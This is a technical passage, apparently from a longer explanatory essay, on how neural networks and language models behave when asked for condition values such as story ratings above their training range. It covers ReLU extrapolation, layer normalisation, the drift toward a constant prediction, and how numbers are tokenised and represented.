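Each extra rating point multiplies the odds in favour of that token by about 1.65. Within the training range, the loss limits this effect because it rises if the model becomes more certain than the stories justify, but nothing limits it above 8.

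The change is much larger over a longer text. If a passage contains 100 such choices, all independent, the model picks the favoured token every time in about 3 passages in a million at a rating of 8, just under 1% at 10, and 97% at 20. A developer who asks for many excellent stories at a rating of 20 therefore gets the same story, word for word, almost every time, and it may be good or bad.

Hein and colleagues prove a general version for classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of several classes as a language model picks one of many tokens. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters a last region, where every class's logit follows a straight line. If the slopes differ, the class whose logit has the largest slope pulls away from the rest, and its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within any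 region, because their logits would then have the same slope and neither could pull away from the other. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition, unless its output were constant anyway. A classifier made from the networks of Hong and Kratsios would violate it by design, because all its slopes are zero beyond the last data point.

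The class whose logit rises fastest need not be the most likely one inside the training range. Suppose one token has the logit $0.5c$ and its only rival has $0.4c + 2$. The rival is more likely at every rating from 1 to 8, with a probability of 0.87 at 1 and 0.77 at 8. The two are equally likely at 20, and at 50 the first token has a probability of 0.95. Far outside the range, the outcome depends on a small difference in slope, which the data may determine poorly.

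Dividing all logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before applying softmax only moves the problem to more extreme requests, and it makes the model less accurate at the ratings it learned. With a temperature of 2, the favoured token in the table would have a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.9997 at a request of 20, but it would reach 0.9997 at a request of 36.

Feeding in the logarithm of the rating slows the growth further. If the logit difference has the same value and slope at $c = 8$ but is linear in $\log c$, it reaches 5.7 at 20 and 9.3 at 50, compared with 8 and 23 when the network receives the rating itself. The favoured token still has a probability above 0.999 at a requested rating of 50.

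Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks, which become certain far from their training data, with radial basis function networks, whose units respond to an input according to its distance from particular training examples. Far from all of these examples, every unit outputs practically zero, so the logits become equal and each class gets the same probability. To make ordinary image classifiers less certain, the researchers filled half of each training batch with noise images, altered these to make the classifier as confident as possible, and then trained it to give all classes equal probability on them. Confidence on unfamiliar images fell sharply, without much loss on the original task.

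Equal probabilities from a classifier indicate uncertainty, but a language model that gave every token equal probability would choose each one at random from its whole vocabulary. Someone training the story model for requests above 8 would have to decide what it should write instead, and one obvious choice is the stories that suit an 8.

The theorem does not strictly apply to the image classifiers of Hein and colleagues, because every pixel lies between 0 and 1 and the input cannot be multiplied without limit. The same is true of a rating on a 10-point scale, but some game scores have no upper limit.

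### Other activation functions

ReLU networks continue in a straight line, but networks with other activation functions continue in other ways. Xu and colleagues tested three others and found that extrapolation worked when the activation function resembled the target function. Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off on both sides, extrapolated well when the target was also a tanh and the training range was wide enough, but badly on other targets. Quadratic activations worked for quadratic targets in networks of two layers, but not in networks of four, because stacking layers produces polynomials of higher degree. Networks with cosine activations were so hard to train with many input variables that the researchers tried cosine targets with only one or two.

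Rocha and colleagues compared ReLU with two smooth alternatives on the target $x^2$, with 64 units and training data from −3 to 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continues at roughly the slope of the curve at the edge, which is 6, so at $x = 6$ it reaches about 27, while the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, rose past 9, the value at the edge of the data, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output of a network of bounded units can therefore keep rising outside the training range before it levels off.

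The third function, GELU, matters more in practice because transformers, the networks behind current language models, commonly use it or a close relative. Its formula is

$$\operatorname{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For large positive $z$ the function is almost exactly $z$, and for large negative $z$ it is almost zero. It is natural to conclude that a GELU network climbs on one side and flattens on the other.

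The measurement showed otherwise, for a reason that two units are enough to demonstrate. A unit whose input weight is positive grows as the input rises, and a unit whose input weight is negative grows as the input falls. Adding one of each gives

$$\operatorname{GELU}(x) + \operatorname{GELU}(-x) = x\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where erf is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The sum is 0.68 at an input of 1 and 2.99 at 3, and it is 2.99 at −3 as well. It grows on both sides. In the trained network, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Together they gave it a slope of 5.50 on the far right and −5.93 on the far left. At an input of 200 the output was about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

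Of fifteen such networks, with widths from 4 to 128, fourteen had units with positive input weights and units with negative ones, and diverged on both sides. In the remaining one, all input weights were positive, and the output flattened on the left. For a request above the observed maximum, only the upper side matters, and there a GELU network continues with a slope set by its units with positive input weights. Within the tested window, up to an input of 6, the GELU network's line was a decent approximation of the parabola, and closer to it than the other two networks.

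Rocha and colleagues also separate two reasons for failure that are easy to confuse on a plot. A network may be unable to represent the right answer, as a ReLU network is with a parabola, or it may be able to represent the answer but have had no training data for the relevant part. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, yet after training on three teeth it will not produce the other forty-seven. A rating effect that rises steadily and then goes flat at 9 is a problem of the second kind. A ReLU network could easily learn the flat part if its training data included stories rated 9 and 10, but not from stories rated 8 at most.

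### Where the theory stops

The proof by Xu and colleagues concerns a whole input that moves away from the origin. A condition value is usually one number among many, and the rest of the input stays fixed as that number grows. The fixed part then acts like the constant $b$ in the calculation above, and may be large. If the rest of the input is a hundred times as influential as one rating point, about 47% of the units have yet to reach their final state at a rating of 10. Few units switch between 8 and 10, so the output would be nearly straight there, but its slope could change many times before the requested rating reaches several hundred. The theorem still holds, but the output settles into its final straight line only at much higher ratings.

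The proof also assumes squared loss and infinite width, whereas language models train on logarithmic loss and real networks are finite. The argument from regions needs neither assumption, so a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a straight line whatever its loss, but the evidence for how quickly this happens comes from the proof and from experiments with small networks that learned simple formulas. Agents built from plain feedforward networks, the type used in those experiments, can also fail more abruptly than a straight line in one output suggests, because a slightly wrong action leads to a state that the recordings may not contain.

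Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about divergence to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation. Transformers fall outside this claim because layer normalisation rescales their activations, so a larger rating need not produce larger activations.

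## When the output stops responding: normalisation and the return to a constant

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so a larger rating can change the direction of the activation vector but not its length. Because the direction can change only by a limited amount, the network's output levels off as the rating grows instead of continuing in a straight line.

For a vector $z$ of activations, the operation is

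$$\operatorname{LN}(z)_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the entries and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Many networks then multiply each entry by a learned number and add another. These numbers are the same for every input, so they do not bring back the original size.

### A worked case with two entries

Suppose the story model represents the requested subject and the opening lines by the context vector (8, 0), and a rating of $c$ by the condition vector (0, $c$). It adds the two and normalises the sum. Subtracting the mean before rescaling would turn almost any two-entry vector into (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so this example only divides the sum by its length. The next layer multiplies the second entry by 10. For comparison, the last column extends the output in a straight line from a rating of 8, using its slope at that point.

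| Rating requested | Context entry | Condition entry | Output | Straight line from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 25.6 |
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 9.95 | 38.9 |

At a request of 10, the two outputs hardly differ. Normalisation matters at 50 and 80, where the straight line is off the scale and the normalised output has almost stopped moving. The normalised output can never exceed 10, because the condition entry can never exceed 1.

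Normalisation also shrinks the context entry as the rating rises. A different subject might have the context vector (−8, 0). At a rating of 8 the two normalised vectors are 1.41 apart, but at 80 they are only 0.20 apart, so the later layers receive nearly the same vector for a ghost story as for a romance. A developer who requests an extremely high rating may therefore get a story that ignores the requested subject, even though the network has learned what a high rating means.

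Normalisation also limits how certain a language model can become. Most current language models normalise once more just before they compute the logits. If the logit difference between two tokens is 4 times the condition entry, the favoured token has a probability of 0.94 at a rating of 8 and at most 0.982 at any rating. In the earlier example without normalisation, the probability approached 1 as the request grew. The limit depends on the weights, however. With a factor of 40 instead of 4, the model would already be practically certain at a rating of 8.

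### The range in which a number registers

A transformer can keep the rating and the context in separate vectors by giving the rating its own position in the input. Normalisation then rescales the rating separately, which protects the context but can erase the rating. If the network represents the rating as $c\,w$, the number $c$ multiplied by a learned vector $w$, dividing by the vector's length gives the same result for every positive $c$. The result depends on the size of $c$ only if the vector also contains a part of fixed size, such as the bias vector $b$ in $c\,w + b$.

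Lin, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *NuTime*, analysed this combination because they wanted a single network to process measurements as different as temperatures and altitudes. They multiplied the bias by an adjustable number $k$, normally 1. Without the learned scale and shift, the normalised vector is

$$y = \frac{c\,w + k\,b}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_w^2 + k^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations from which the entries of $w$ and $b$ were drawn. If $c$ is far above $k$, the bias hardly matters and $y$ settles at $w/\sigma_w$. If $c$ is far below $k$, it settles at $b/\sigma_b$. The vector carries usable information about the number only when the number is roughly as large as $k$.

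The effect on ratings is easiest to see as an angle. If $w$ and $b$ have the same length and are perpendicular, as high-dimensional random vectors nearly are, the normalised vector points $\arctan(k/c)$ away from $w$. With $k = 1$, that angle is 45° at a rating of 1, 8.1° at 7, 7.1° at 8 and 5.7° at 10, so all ratings above 8 span only 7.1°. With $k = 10$, the angle is 45° at a rating of 10, and ratings above 8 span 51°. Dividing every rating by 10 before input has the same effect, so a routine choice of units affects how soon a network stops responding.

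A small change in angle can still produce a large change in output. For the model to write better stories at 8 than at 7, its later layers have to respond strongly to a change of one degree. Suppose they have learned to output the rating itself, and they respond just as strongly to each degree above 8 as they did at 8. The output is then 9.6 at a request of 10 and 14.8 at 50, and it levels off at about 16, twice the highest rating in the data. Normalisation guarantees that the output levels off, but the level it reaches depends on what the later layers learned near the edge of the training range.

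These calculations use random vectors, and training can change the lengths of $w$ and $b$. Lin and colleagues ran nine copies of the combination in parallel so that they did not have to rely on training to find the right scale. The values of $k$ ranged from 0.0001 to 10,000, each ten times the last, and the results were averaged with more weight on the copies whose $k$ was close to the number. Setting $k$ equal to the number would not have worked, because $c$ would then cancel out of the formula.

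Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*, report a similar limit in a transformer modelled on GPT-2 that represents every number $c$ as one learned vector multiplied by $c$. They describe this default as mainly sensitive to numbers around 1. To cover a wider range, they use several vectors, each multiplied by $\tanh(10^i c)$ for a different $i$. With three vectors, the slowest of these factors to level off is $\tanh(c/10)$, which is 0.66 at 8, 0.76 at 10 and 0.9999 at 50. A story model with this encoding would receive practically the same input for every rating above 50. In a test on weather data, using seven vectors instead of one lowered the error from 0.00429 to 0.00411, which is within the margin of error. They had scaled the temperatures to a variance of 1, so one vector already covered most of the range.

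A wider range lets a network distinguish a request for 10 from a request for 8, but it doesn't determine how the story should differ.

### One normalised layer bounds the output

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that levelling off is a general property of very wide networks with layer normalisation. Like Xu and colleagues, they studied an idealised, infinitely wide network that predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example. Their results concern the output averaged over random starting weights.

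For fully connected networks without layer normalisation, they prove that there is a finite training set for which this average output grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. The activation function must be positively homogeneous of degree $n > 0.5$, which means that multiplying its input by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^n$. ReLU meets this condition with $n = 1$. The proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly the same direction. Ratings from 1 to 8 do so when the rating is the only input, since they are all positive.

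The main theorem gives the opposite result for networks with at least one layer normalisation anywhere. For every finite training set, there is a limit that the average output of such a network never exceeds, however extreme the input. The theorem also assumes that no training example is redundant under the network's measure of similarity, which formally means that the matrix of similarities between the examples has a smallest eigenvalue above zero. The bound holds because layer normalisation keeps the similarity of an input to itself below a constant, whereas in an ordinary network it grows without limit. The average output is a weighted sum of bounded similarities, so it is bounded too.

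One extension covers activation functions that behave like ReLU only for large inputs, such as GELU. Another covers networks with attention that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. In such a network, the similarity between two inputs depends only on an angle like the one in Lin and colleagues' analysis. With $k = 1$, a rating of 8 is 1.4° from a rating of 10, 7.1° from a rating of a million and 38° from a rating of 1, so the network places a request for a million much closer to the 8s than to the 1s.

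The bound can be far too high to be useful. It rises with the largest target in the training data and with the number of examples, and it rises further if some examples are hard to tell apart. For eight examples with targets up to 8, it is at least about 23. Ziomek and colleagues derived it for the worst possible training set and acknowledge that it may not be tight for an average one.

#### Weights that fit the data and break the bound

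The guarantee depends on how gradient descent finds the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, for any limit, a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data perfectly but produce an output above that limit at some input.

In the two-entry example, call the condition entry after normalisation $u$. It is at most 0.71 for ratings up to 8, so adding the unit $M \operatorname{ReLU}(u - 0.75)$ to the output changes nothing in the training range. At a rating of 10, $u$ is 0.78, and with $M = 1000$ the unit adds 31 to the output. Each such network has a bounded output, but no single bound holds for every $M$. Even with layer normalisation, then, networks that agree throughout the training range can differ by arbitrarily large amounts at unseen ratings. In wide networks, however, gradient descent from ordinary starting weights doesn't produce enormous outputs.

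#### Tests on small networks

Ziomek and colleagues tested the theory on networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. They trained the networks on three one-dimensional targets, a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic, using five random starts for each. Outside the training range, the network without layer normalisation continued the trend it had at the edge of the data. The outputs of networks with layer normalisation quickly levelled off, with no significant difference between placing it before the first hidden layer, before the last or before both.

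Levelling off was wrong for the straight-line target, and the paper states that it does not claim to have solved extrapolation. "Stable" in the title means only that the output stays bounded.

Whether a bounded answer is better depends on the data. It was better in a test on 45,730 protein structures, each described by nine measurements. The researchers trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. This is close to a request above the observed maximum, although larger proteins may differ in their other measurements too. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in the target, a distance that reflects how similar two structures are. The plain network explained 31%, and XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, explained 27%. On small proteins left out of training,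 all the methods were within a few points of 60%. The plain network did worse on the larger proteins because it made more extreme predictions. Errors grew with surface area for every method, but the normalised networks had smaller errors on the largest proteins.

### The return to a constant

A network can also stop responding in a way that has nothing to do with a plateau above the data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on images and text and then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as a handwritten 6 at steeper and steeper angles or a photograph of a car under more and more noise. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions became more alike and drifted toward the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimise training loss if the network could not see its input:

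$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

This constant prediction depends on the loss. For a network that reads a story and predicts its rating, the best constant under squared loss is the average rating, 5. If the network instead outputs a probability for each rating, the best constant is the proportion of stories in the collection with each rating. If it outputs both an estimate and its uncertainty and is trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the best constant is the average rating together with the spread of all ratings, so the network should report more uncertainty about unfamiliar stories.

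Kang and colleagues looked for the drift in eight datasets with these three losses. They used convolutional networks, which detect local patterns, for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant that it could only guess, and a score of 1 that it was always right. In dataset after dataset, the predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution as this score rose. Networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which rules out the simplest explanation, that unfamiliar inputs merely make every output smaller.

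Only one of the eight datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews, contained text. Of the unfamiliar reviews, the researchers kept only those the network had misclassified, which probably favoured low-confidence predictions. Most of the evidence for language models comes from other work.

#### Activations that shrink until the biases take over

According to Kang and colleagues, each layer's weights after training respond strongly to only a few directions in its input space, and training inputs produce activations that lie mostly along these directions. An unfamiliar input produces activations that lie partly along other directions, which the weights mostly suppress. The signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output consists mainly of the bias terms, which are the same for every input and add up to something close to the optimal constant solution.

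A single layer with two inputs is enough to illustrate this. Suppose it predicts a story's rating as

$$0.375\,x_1 + 5$$

and takes no notice of $x_2$, because $x_2$ was always near zero in training. A familiar story with activations (8, 0) gets a prediction of 8. An unfamiliar one with activations (0, 8) is just as large but gets a 5, which is the bias and also the average of the collection.

The researchers measured both parts in networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. In the later layers, the signal passing through the weights shrank as rotation or noise increased. When they fed zeros into one of the final layers, so that only bias terms contributed, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. Trends were similar in networks with no normalisation, with layer normalisation and with batch normalisation (which rescales activations across a group of examples),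 so layer normalisation is not the cause of the drift.

They also proved a simplified version for deep ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. If the network is sufficiently deep and wide, gradient descent leads to weights that respond almost entirely to a single direction at each layer. An input with almost no component in that direction at even one layer therefore produces an output near zero. If the final layer has a bias term, the output is instead near the bias, which is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or 1) of the hardest training examples. This bias matches the optimal constant solution if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set. The theorem is narrower than the experiments and assumes inputs of length at most 1.

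#### Inputs that move the prediction further away

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions, one of which involves images of digits altered to mislead a classifier. The classifier's predictions were further from the constant on these images than on ordinary ones, although the altered images were less familiar. The activations had grown at every layer. The altered images probably lined up unusually well with the network's weights because they had been optimised against it.

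The other exception is more instructive because nobody designed it to mislead the network. When researchers blurred photographs of faces, the predictions of a network trained to estimate age moved back toward the constant. When they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the image, the network predicted higher and higher ages, and the activations in one of its layers grew. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, so the noise led it to predict extreme ages.

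### Why a growing rating is more like noise on a face

A rating that enters as a number resembles impulse noise in this respect. The network has learned to use the rating because the loss depends on it, so the weights respond to the direction in which a larger rating pushes the activations. In the one-layer example, raising $x_1$ from 8 to 16 takes the prediction from 8 to 11, while raising $x_2$ by any amount leaves it at 5. Both inputs are outside the support, but only $x_2$, which grows along an unused direction, leads back to the average.

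The proof by Kang and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it assumes a limit on the input's length, which a growing number eventually exceeds. Ziomek and colleagues give another reason why images behave differently. Two training inputs with very many entries are usually almost perpendicular, so they rarely meet the condition under which the output of a network without normalisation must grow without bound. Single ratings always meet it, because any two positive numbers point the same way.

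Rocha and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2026. They attribute the drift to a combination of many inputs, normalised activations and a softmax output, and expect divergence where all three are absent. Softmax is a weaker explanation than the other two, because the near-certain classifiers of Hein and colleagues also have a softmax output, yet their predictions are usually far from the average.

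With normalisation, the output can still follow a straight line in the normalised value. In the two-entry example, the output is 10 times the normalised condition entry. That entry is already 0.71 at a rating of 8 and cannot exceed 1, so the line ends early. The feedforward parts of a transformer also work on normalised activations, so they can continue their last trend only over a short range.

When the requested rating is high enough, a normalised network's output can still reflect a high rating but return to an average over subjects. This happens because normalisation puts the condition entry near 1 and shrinks the context entry almost to zero.

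### Levelling off at the top or returning to the average

When a developer requests a story rated 10, it matters a great deal whether the network levels off or returns to a constant. If the story model holds at what it learned for 8, the request is harmless, because the developer gets the same stories as with a request for 8, which are the best the model can write on demand. If it returns to the average of all ratings, the stories average 5, and a request for 6 would have been better. A developer can ensure the first outcome by replacing every request above 8 with an 8.

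"Average" can mean two things for a model that writes text. A language model that ignored its whole input would give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training data. This is the optimal constant solution in the strict sense, and it would be easy to spot because the output would be a jumble of common words. A model that ignores only the rating still uses the subject and the opening lines, and it writes fluent stories drawn from the blend of all eight ratings.

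These stories would vary in quality. If 5% of the collection has a rating of 8, about 5 in every 100 stories from the blend are as good as a typical 8, and some are as bad as a 1. A model that holds at the top rating writes stories of a much narrower range, so a developer can compare the spread of the scores as well as their mean. To reproduce the blend for this comparison, the developer can request stories at ratings from 1 to 8 in the same proportions as the collection and mix them. This works even if the model has never had to write without a rating.

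Rocha and colleagues consider a return to the constant more dangerous in some respects than a line that runs off the scale, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion. That seems right for stories, since a model might also write a competent, dull story because the subject is difficult, and readers would be unlikely to suspect the condition value of 10.

#### Choosing what the network falls back on

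The composition of the training data determines the constant, so developers can influence it. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that could classify an image or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining earned nothing. One network learned to predict the reward for each option. With ten classes, choosing any fixed class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. This network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier, trained to name the correct class, almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. The two did about equally well on familiar images, but the ordinary classifier did increasingly worse than the other network on unfamiliar ones.

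Similarly, if the developer removed the weakest stories, raising the collection's average from 5 to 7, a model that returned to the average would write better stories when asked for a 10. However, it would have less data to train on.

The fallback need not be the average of the whole collection, though. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) proposes that a language model learns a "blind guess" during finetuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Finetuning can build on what the pretrained model already knows about a question, but when the question is unfamiliar, the model lowers its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. In tests with trivia questions, the model's answers to unfamiliar questions drifted toward the answers in the unfamiliar finetuning examples rather than those in the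 whole set.

For the story model, the relevant examples might be a few hundred stories with garbled ratings. If most of these were poor, the model could learn to write poor stories whenever it can't interpret the rating, and its fallback quality would be well below 5. No experiment has tested this with ratings, and whether "10" would count as unfamiliar depends on how the model receives the number. If the rating is a scalar input, a 10 lies along a direction that the network uses all the time, so the model may not treat it as unfamiliar.

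## Numbers written as text: tokens, digits and magnitude

When a developer writes the rating as digits in text, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, and the network looks up an embedding for each token instead of receiving the number itself. The tokeniser may turn "10" into one token or two, which affects whether a request for 10 is new to the model and which of the trained ratings it resembles.

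### How tokenisers cut numbers

Many tokenisers are built with byte pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a large body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. It treats digits like letters, so a number gets its own token only if it is common enough in writing. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, mapped the three-digit strings that had a token in GPT-3's vocabulary. Nearly all multiples of 10 did, but the rest followed no clear pattern, so 710 might be one token and 711 two. Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023), in *Estimating Numbers without Regression*, give the example of a price of 799 dollars, which is split into "79" and "9" and so shares no token with 800, the next whole number.

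Many developers have since switched to tokenisers that split numbers in a regular way. Some use one token per digit, as in PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama. Others have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, as in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These split longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1050 becomes "105" and "0".

Both designs are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the Qwen models among those that use single digits, and newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss among those that use chunks of up to three. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 was the only model tested that uses single digits. The tested models included Qwen3, so the two papers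 contradict each other on Qwen. Qwen's tokeniser is public, so a developer can check this quickly.

### The request for 10, token by token

Suppose the story model has one token per digit. In the story collection, a single digit from 1 to 8 always follows "Rating:". A request for 10 puts a "1" and then a "0" after "Rating:", and "1" labeled the worst stories in the collection.

In a language model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the "1" are the same for "Rating: 10" as for "Rating: 1". While the model writes the story, its attention layers collect information from all the earlier tokens. They could learn to collect the rating from the digit after the colon or from the line break after the number, and either would fit the stories rated 1 to 8 equally well. If they learned to use the digit, a request for 10 gives them the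 signal for the worst stories. If they learned to use the line break, the result may be better, because by then the network has processed both digits and its pretrained layers may have combined them into a ten.

If a model relied on the first digit of the requested rating, the plot of achieved against requested ratings would show steps. Requests from 10 to 19 would produce stories about as good as 1s, requests from 20 to 29 stories like 2s, and requests from 80 to 89 stories like 8s. A plateau or a return to the average would not produce these steps.

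If a tokenizer has a token for every string of up to three digits, "10" is a single token. The model never saw it as a rating in fine-tuning, but unlike a new tag, it has a meaning from pretraining. The effect of prompting with "10" depends on how fine-tuning linked the ratings to the stories. If it linked quality to a direction in embedding space along which larger numbers lie further, the token for 10 lies beyond the token for 8, and the model may write stories at least as good as its 8s. If it linked quality to each of the eight rating tokens separately, none of those links applies to "10", and the model can use only the token's meaning from pretraining.

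Three other requests above the observed maximum show how much the cut matters:

| Request | One token per digit | One token for up to three digits |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | "8", ".", "5" | "8", ".", "5" |
| 11/10 | "1", "1", "/", "1", "0" | "11", "/", "10" |
| 100 | "1", "0", "0" | "100" |

The request for 8.5 is probably the safest, because both tokenisers begin it with "8", the label of the best stories. The model will likely write a story like an 8. The one risk is that the final "5" was the label of average stories, so a model that attends mostly to the last digit would write worse stories. Requests with two decimal places may also be put in the wrong order. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu et al., 2024) mentions that language models have judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, and a model with this error would treat a request for 8.11 as higher than one for 8.9.

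"11/10" can be a fraction equal to 1.1, just above the worst rating in the collection, or an online reviewer's way of saying better than perfect. No story label contained a slash, so fine-tuning gives no evidence about which meaning applies, and the model has to rely on how people write reviews. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the request also begins with "1", which favours the bad outcome.

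In the three-digit design, "100" is a common token that pretraining associates with top marks on a different scale. An 8 would be a terrible score on that scale, but fine-tuning has taught the model that 8 is the best score. With single-digit tokens, the model receives a "1" and two zeros, so a request for 100 has the same weakness as a request for 10.

Three-digit tokens only move the first-digit problem to larger numbers. If the best training episode of a game scored 950, a request for 1050 becomes the tokens "105" and "0", and "105" was the label of a very poor episode.

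A developer can avoid a change in the number of digits by subtracting 1 from every rating before training. The labels then run from 0 to 7, and the request for 10 becomes "9", which is one token in either tokenizer design and doesn't begin with the label of bad stories. However, the model can no longer use what it learned in pretraining about ten out of ten.

### How models represent magnitude

Later layers can combine digit embeddings into a representation of the whole number. Researchers have found several ways these layers encode numbers.

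Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent a multi-digit number with a separate circular code for each digit rather than by its overall magnitude. In a circular code, the ten digits lie in order around a circle, so 9 is next to 0.

A second kind, the Fourier feature, is a wave that repeats at regular intervals along the number line, so one with a period of 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports these features in token embeddings and in the outputs of attention and feedforward layers, and finds that the model's answers depend on them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A helix circles while moving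 steadily in one direction, like a coiled spring. To add two numbers, the models combine the helices for both into the helix for the sum, much as one adds two angles on a clock. Intervening on the helix changed the models' addition accordingly, so the helix isn't just a by-product.

The third kind is a number line that compresses large values. AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, reduced the activations for many numbers to the single dimension that best captured their order. Larger numbers were closer together along it, roughly as on a logarithmic scale. Another group had concluded that the code is linear, because a linear formula could recover the numbers from the activations. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both groups are right, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. A linear formula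 therefore works over a narrow range of numbers even though the code as a whole is compressed.

This does not rule out periodic patterns. The 2026 study planned to search for them only if its linear, logarithmic and power-law curves all had an $R^2$ below 0.20. Every fit had an $R^2$ above 0.68, so that search never ran. But an $R^2$ of 0.68 still leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and a helix combines a linear component with circular ones.

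### Which codes extend past 8

All of these codes can represent a 10, because pretraining included plenty of tens. What the story collection lacks is a link between the code for 10 and a kind of story, and the response depends on which code the model used to learn the links for 1 to 8. The table gives the position of two requests in four simple versions of the codes:

| Code | Position of 10 | Position of 100 |
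|---|---|---|
| Circle that repeats every 10 | 36° from 1, 72° from 8 | Same as 10 |
| Circle that repeats every 100 | 7° beyond 8 | 4° from 1, 29° from 8 |
| Straight line | 2 units beyond 8 | 92 units beyond 8 |
| Logarithmic line (base 10) | 0.10 beyond 8 | 1.10 beyond 8 |

On the circle that repeats every 10, the trained rating nearest to 10 is 1. A network that learned quality from this circle would therefore write some of its worst stories when asked for a 10, even if "10" is a single token, separate from "1". The circle has no unused region to represent ratings higher than those in training. A circle with a period of 100 avoids this problem for a request of 10 but not for a request of 100.

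The lines extend past the trained range of 1 to 8. On a straight line, a request for 100 lies 92 units beyond 8, about 13 times the width of that range. On a logarithmic line, the distance is only about 1.2 times the width. A logarithmic code therefore places extreme requests closer to the trained range, much as taking the logarithm of a scalar input does.

Codes for separate digits can represent a number of any length by using the same ten codes in a new position, but the model still has to learn what a digit in that position means for a story. In a collection with ratings from 1 to 8, the tens position is always empty, so the stories contain no evidence about what a digit there means.

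Every code in the table identifies each rating in the collection uniquely, so a model could fit the stories with any of them. If the ratings ran from 1 to 28, the circle that repeats every 10 would give 5, 15 and 25 the same position, and a network would need one of the other codes to separate them. A model trained on labels that span several tens is therefore more likely to respond sensibly to a request slightly above them.

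Spelling may also interfere with magnitude. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* cites evidence from 2025 that models mix numerical distance with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. By edit distance, "10" is closer to "1" (one change) than to "8" (two changes), although 8 is numerically closer to 10.

### Arithmetic with longer numbers than in training

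Arithmetic is a convenient test of extrapolation in numbers written as text, because every problem has a right answer. Yang and colleagues trained models from scratch on numbers of one to eight digits, with ten million examples for each length, and tested them on longer numbers. They compared tokens of one, two and three digits, splitting the numbers so that the tokens lined up by place value.

In models of 100 million and 900 million parameters, one-digit tokens worked far better than two- or three-digit tokens on numbers longer than those in training. Two-digit tokens did about as well as one-digit tokens on lengths from the training range, at least for adding whole numbers, while three-digit tokens did badly on both. A model of 3 billion parameters, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, did as well with two-digit tokens as with one-digit tokens. With three-digit tokens, it began to handle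 longer numbers but still did worse. Longer tokens are probably harder because the model has more combinations to learn, with a million pairs of three-digit chunks compared with 100 pairs of single digits.

Splitting numbers at random places during training helped the two-digit and three-digit versions with longer numbers, but they still did worse than the single-digit version. Random splitting shows the model the same number in several forms, which makes it harder to rely on one way of splitting it.

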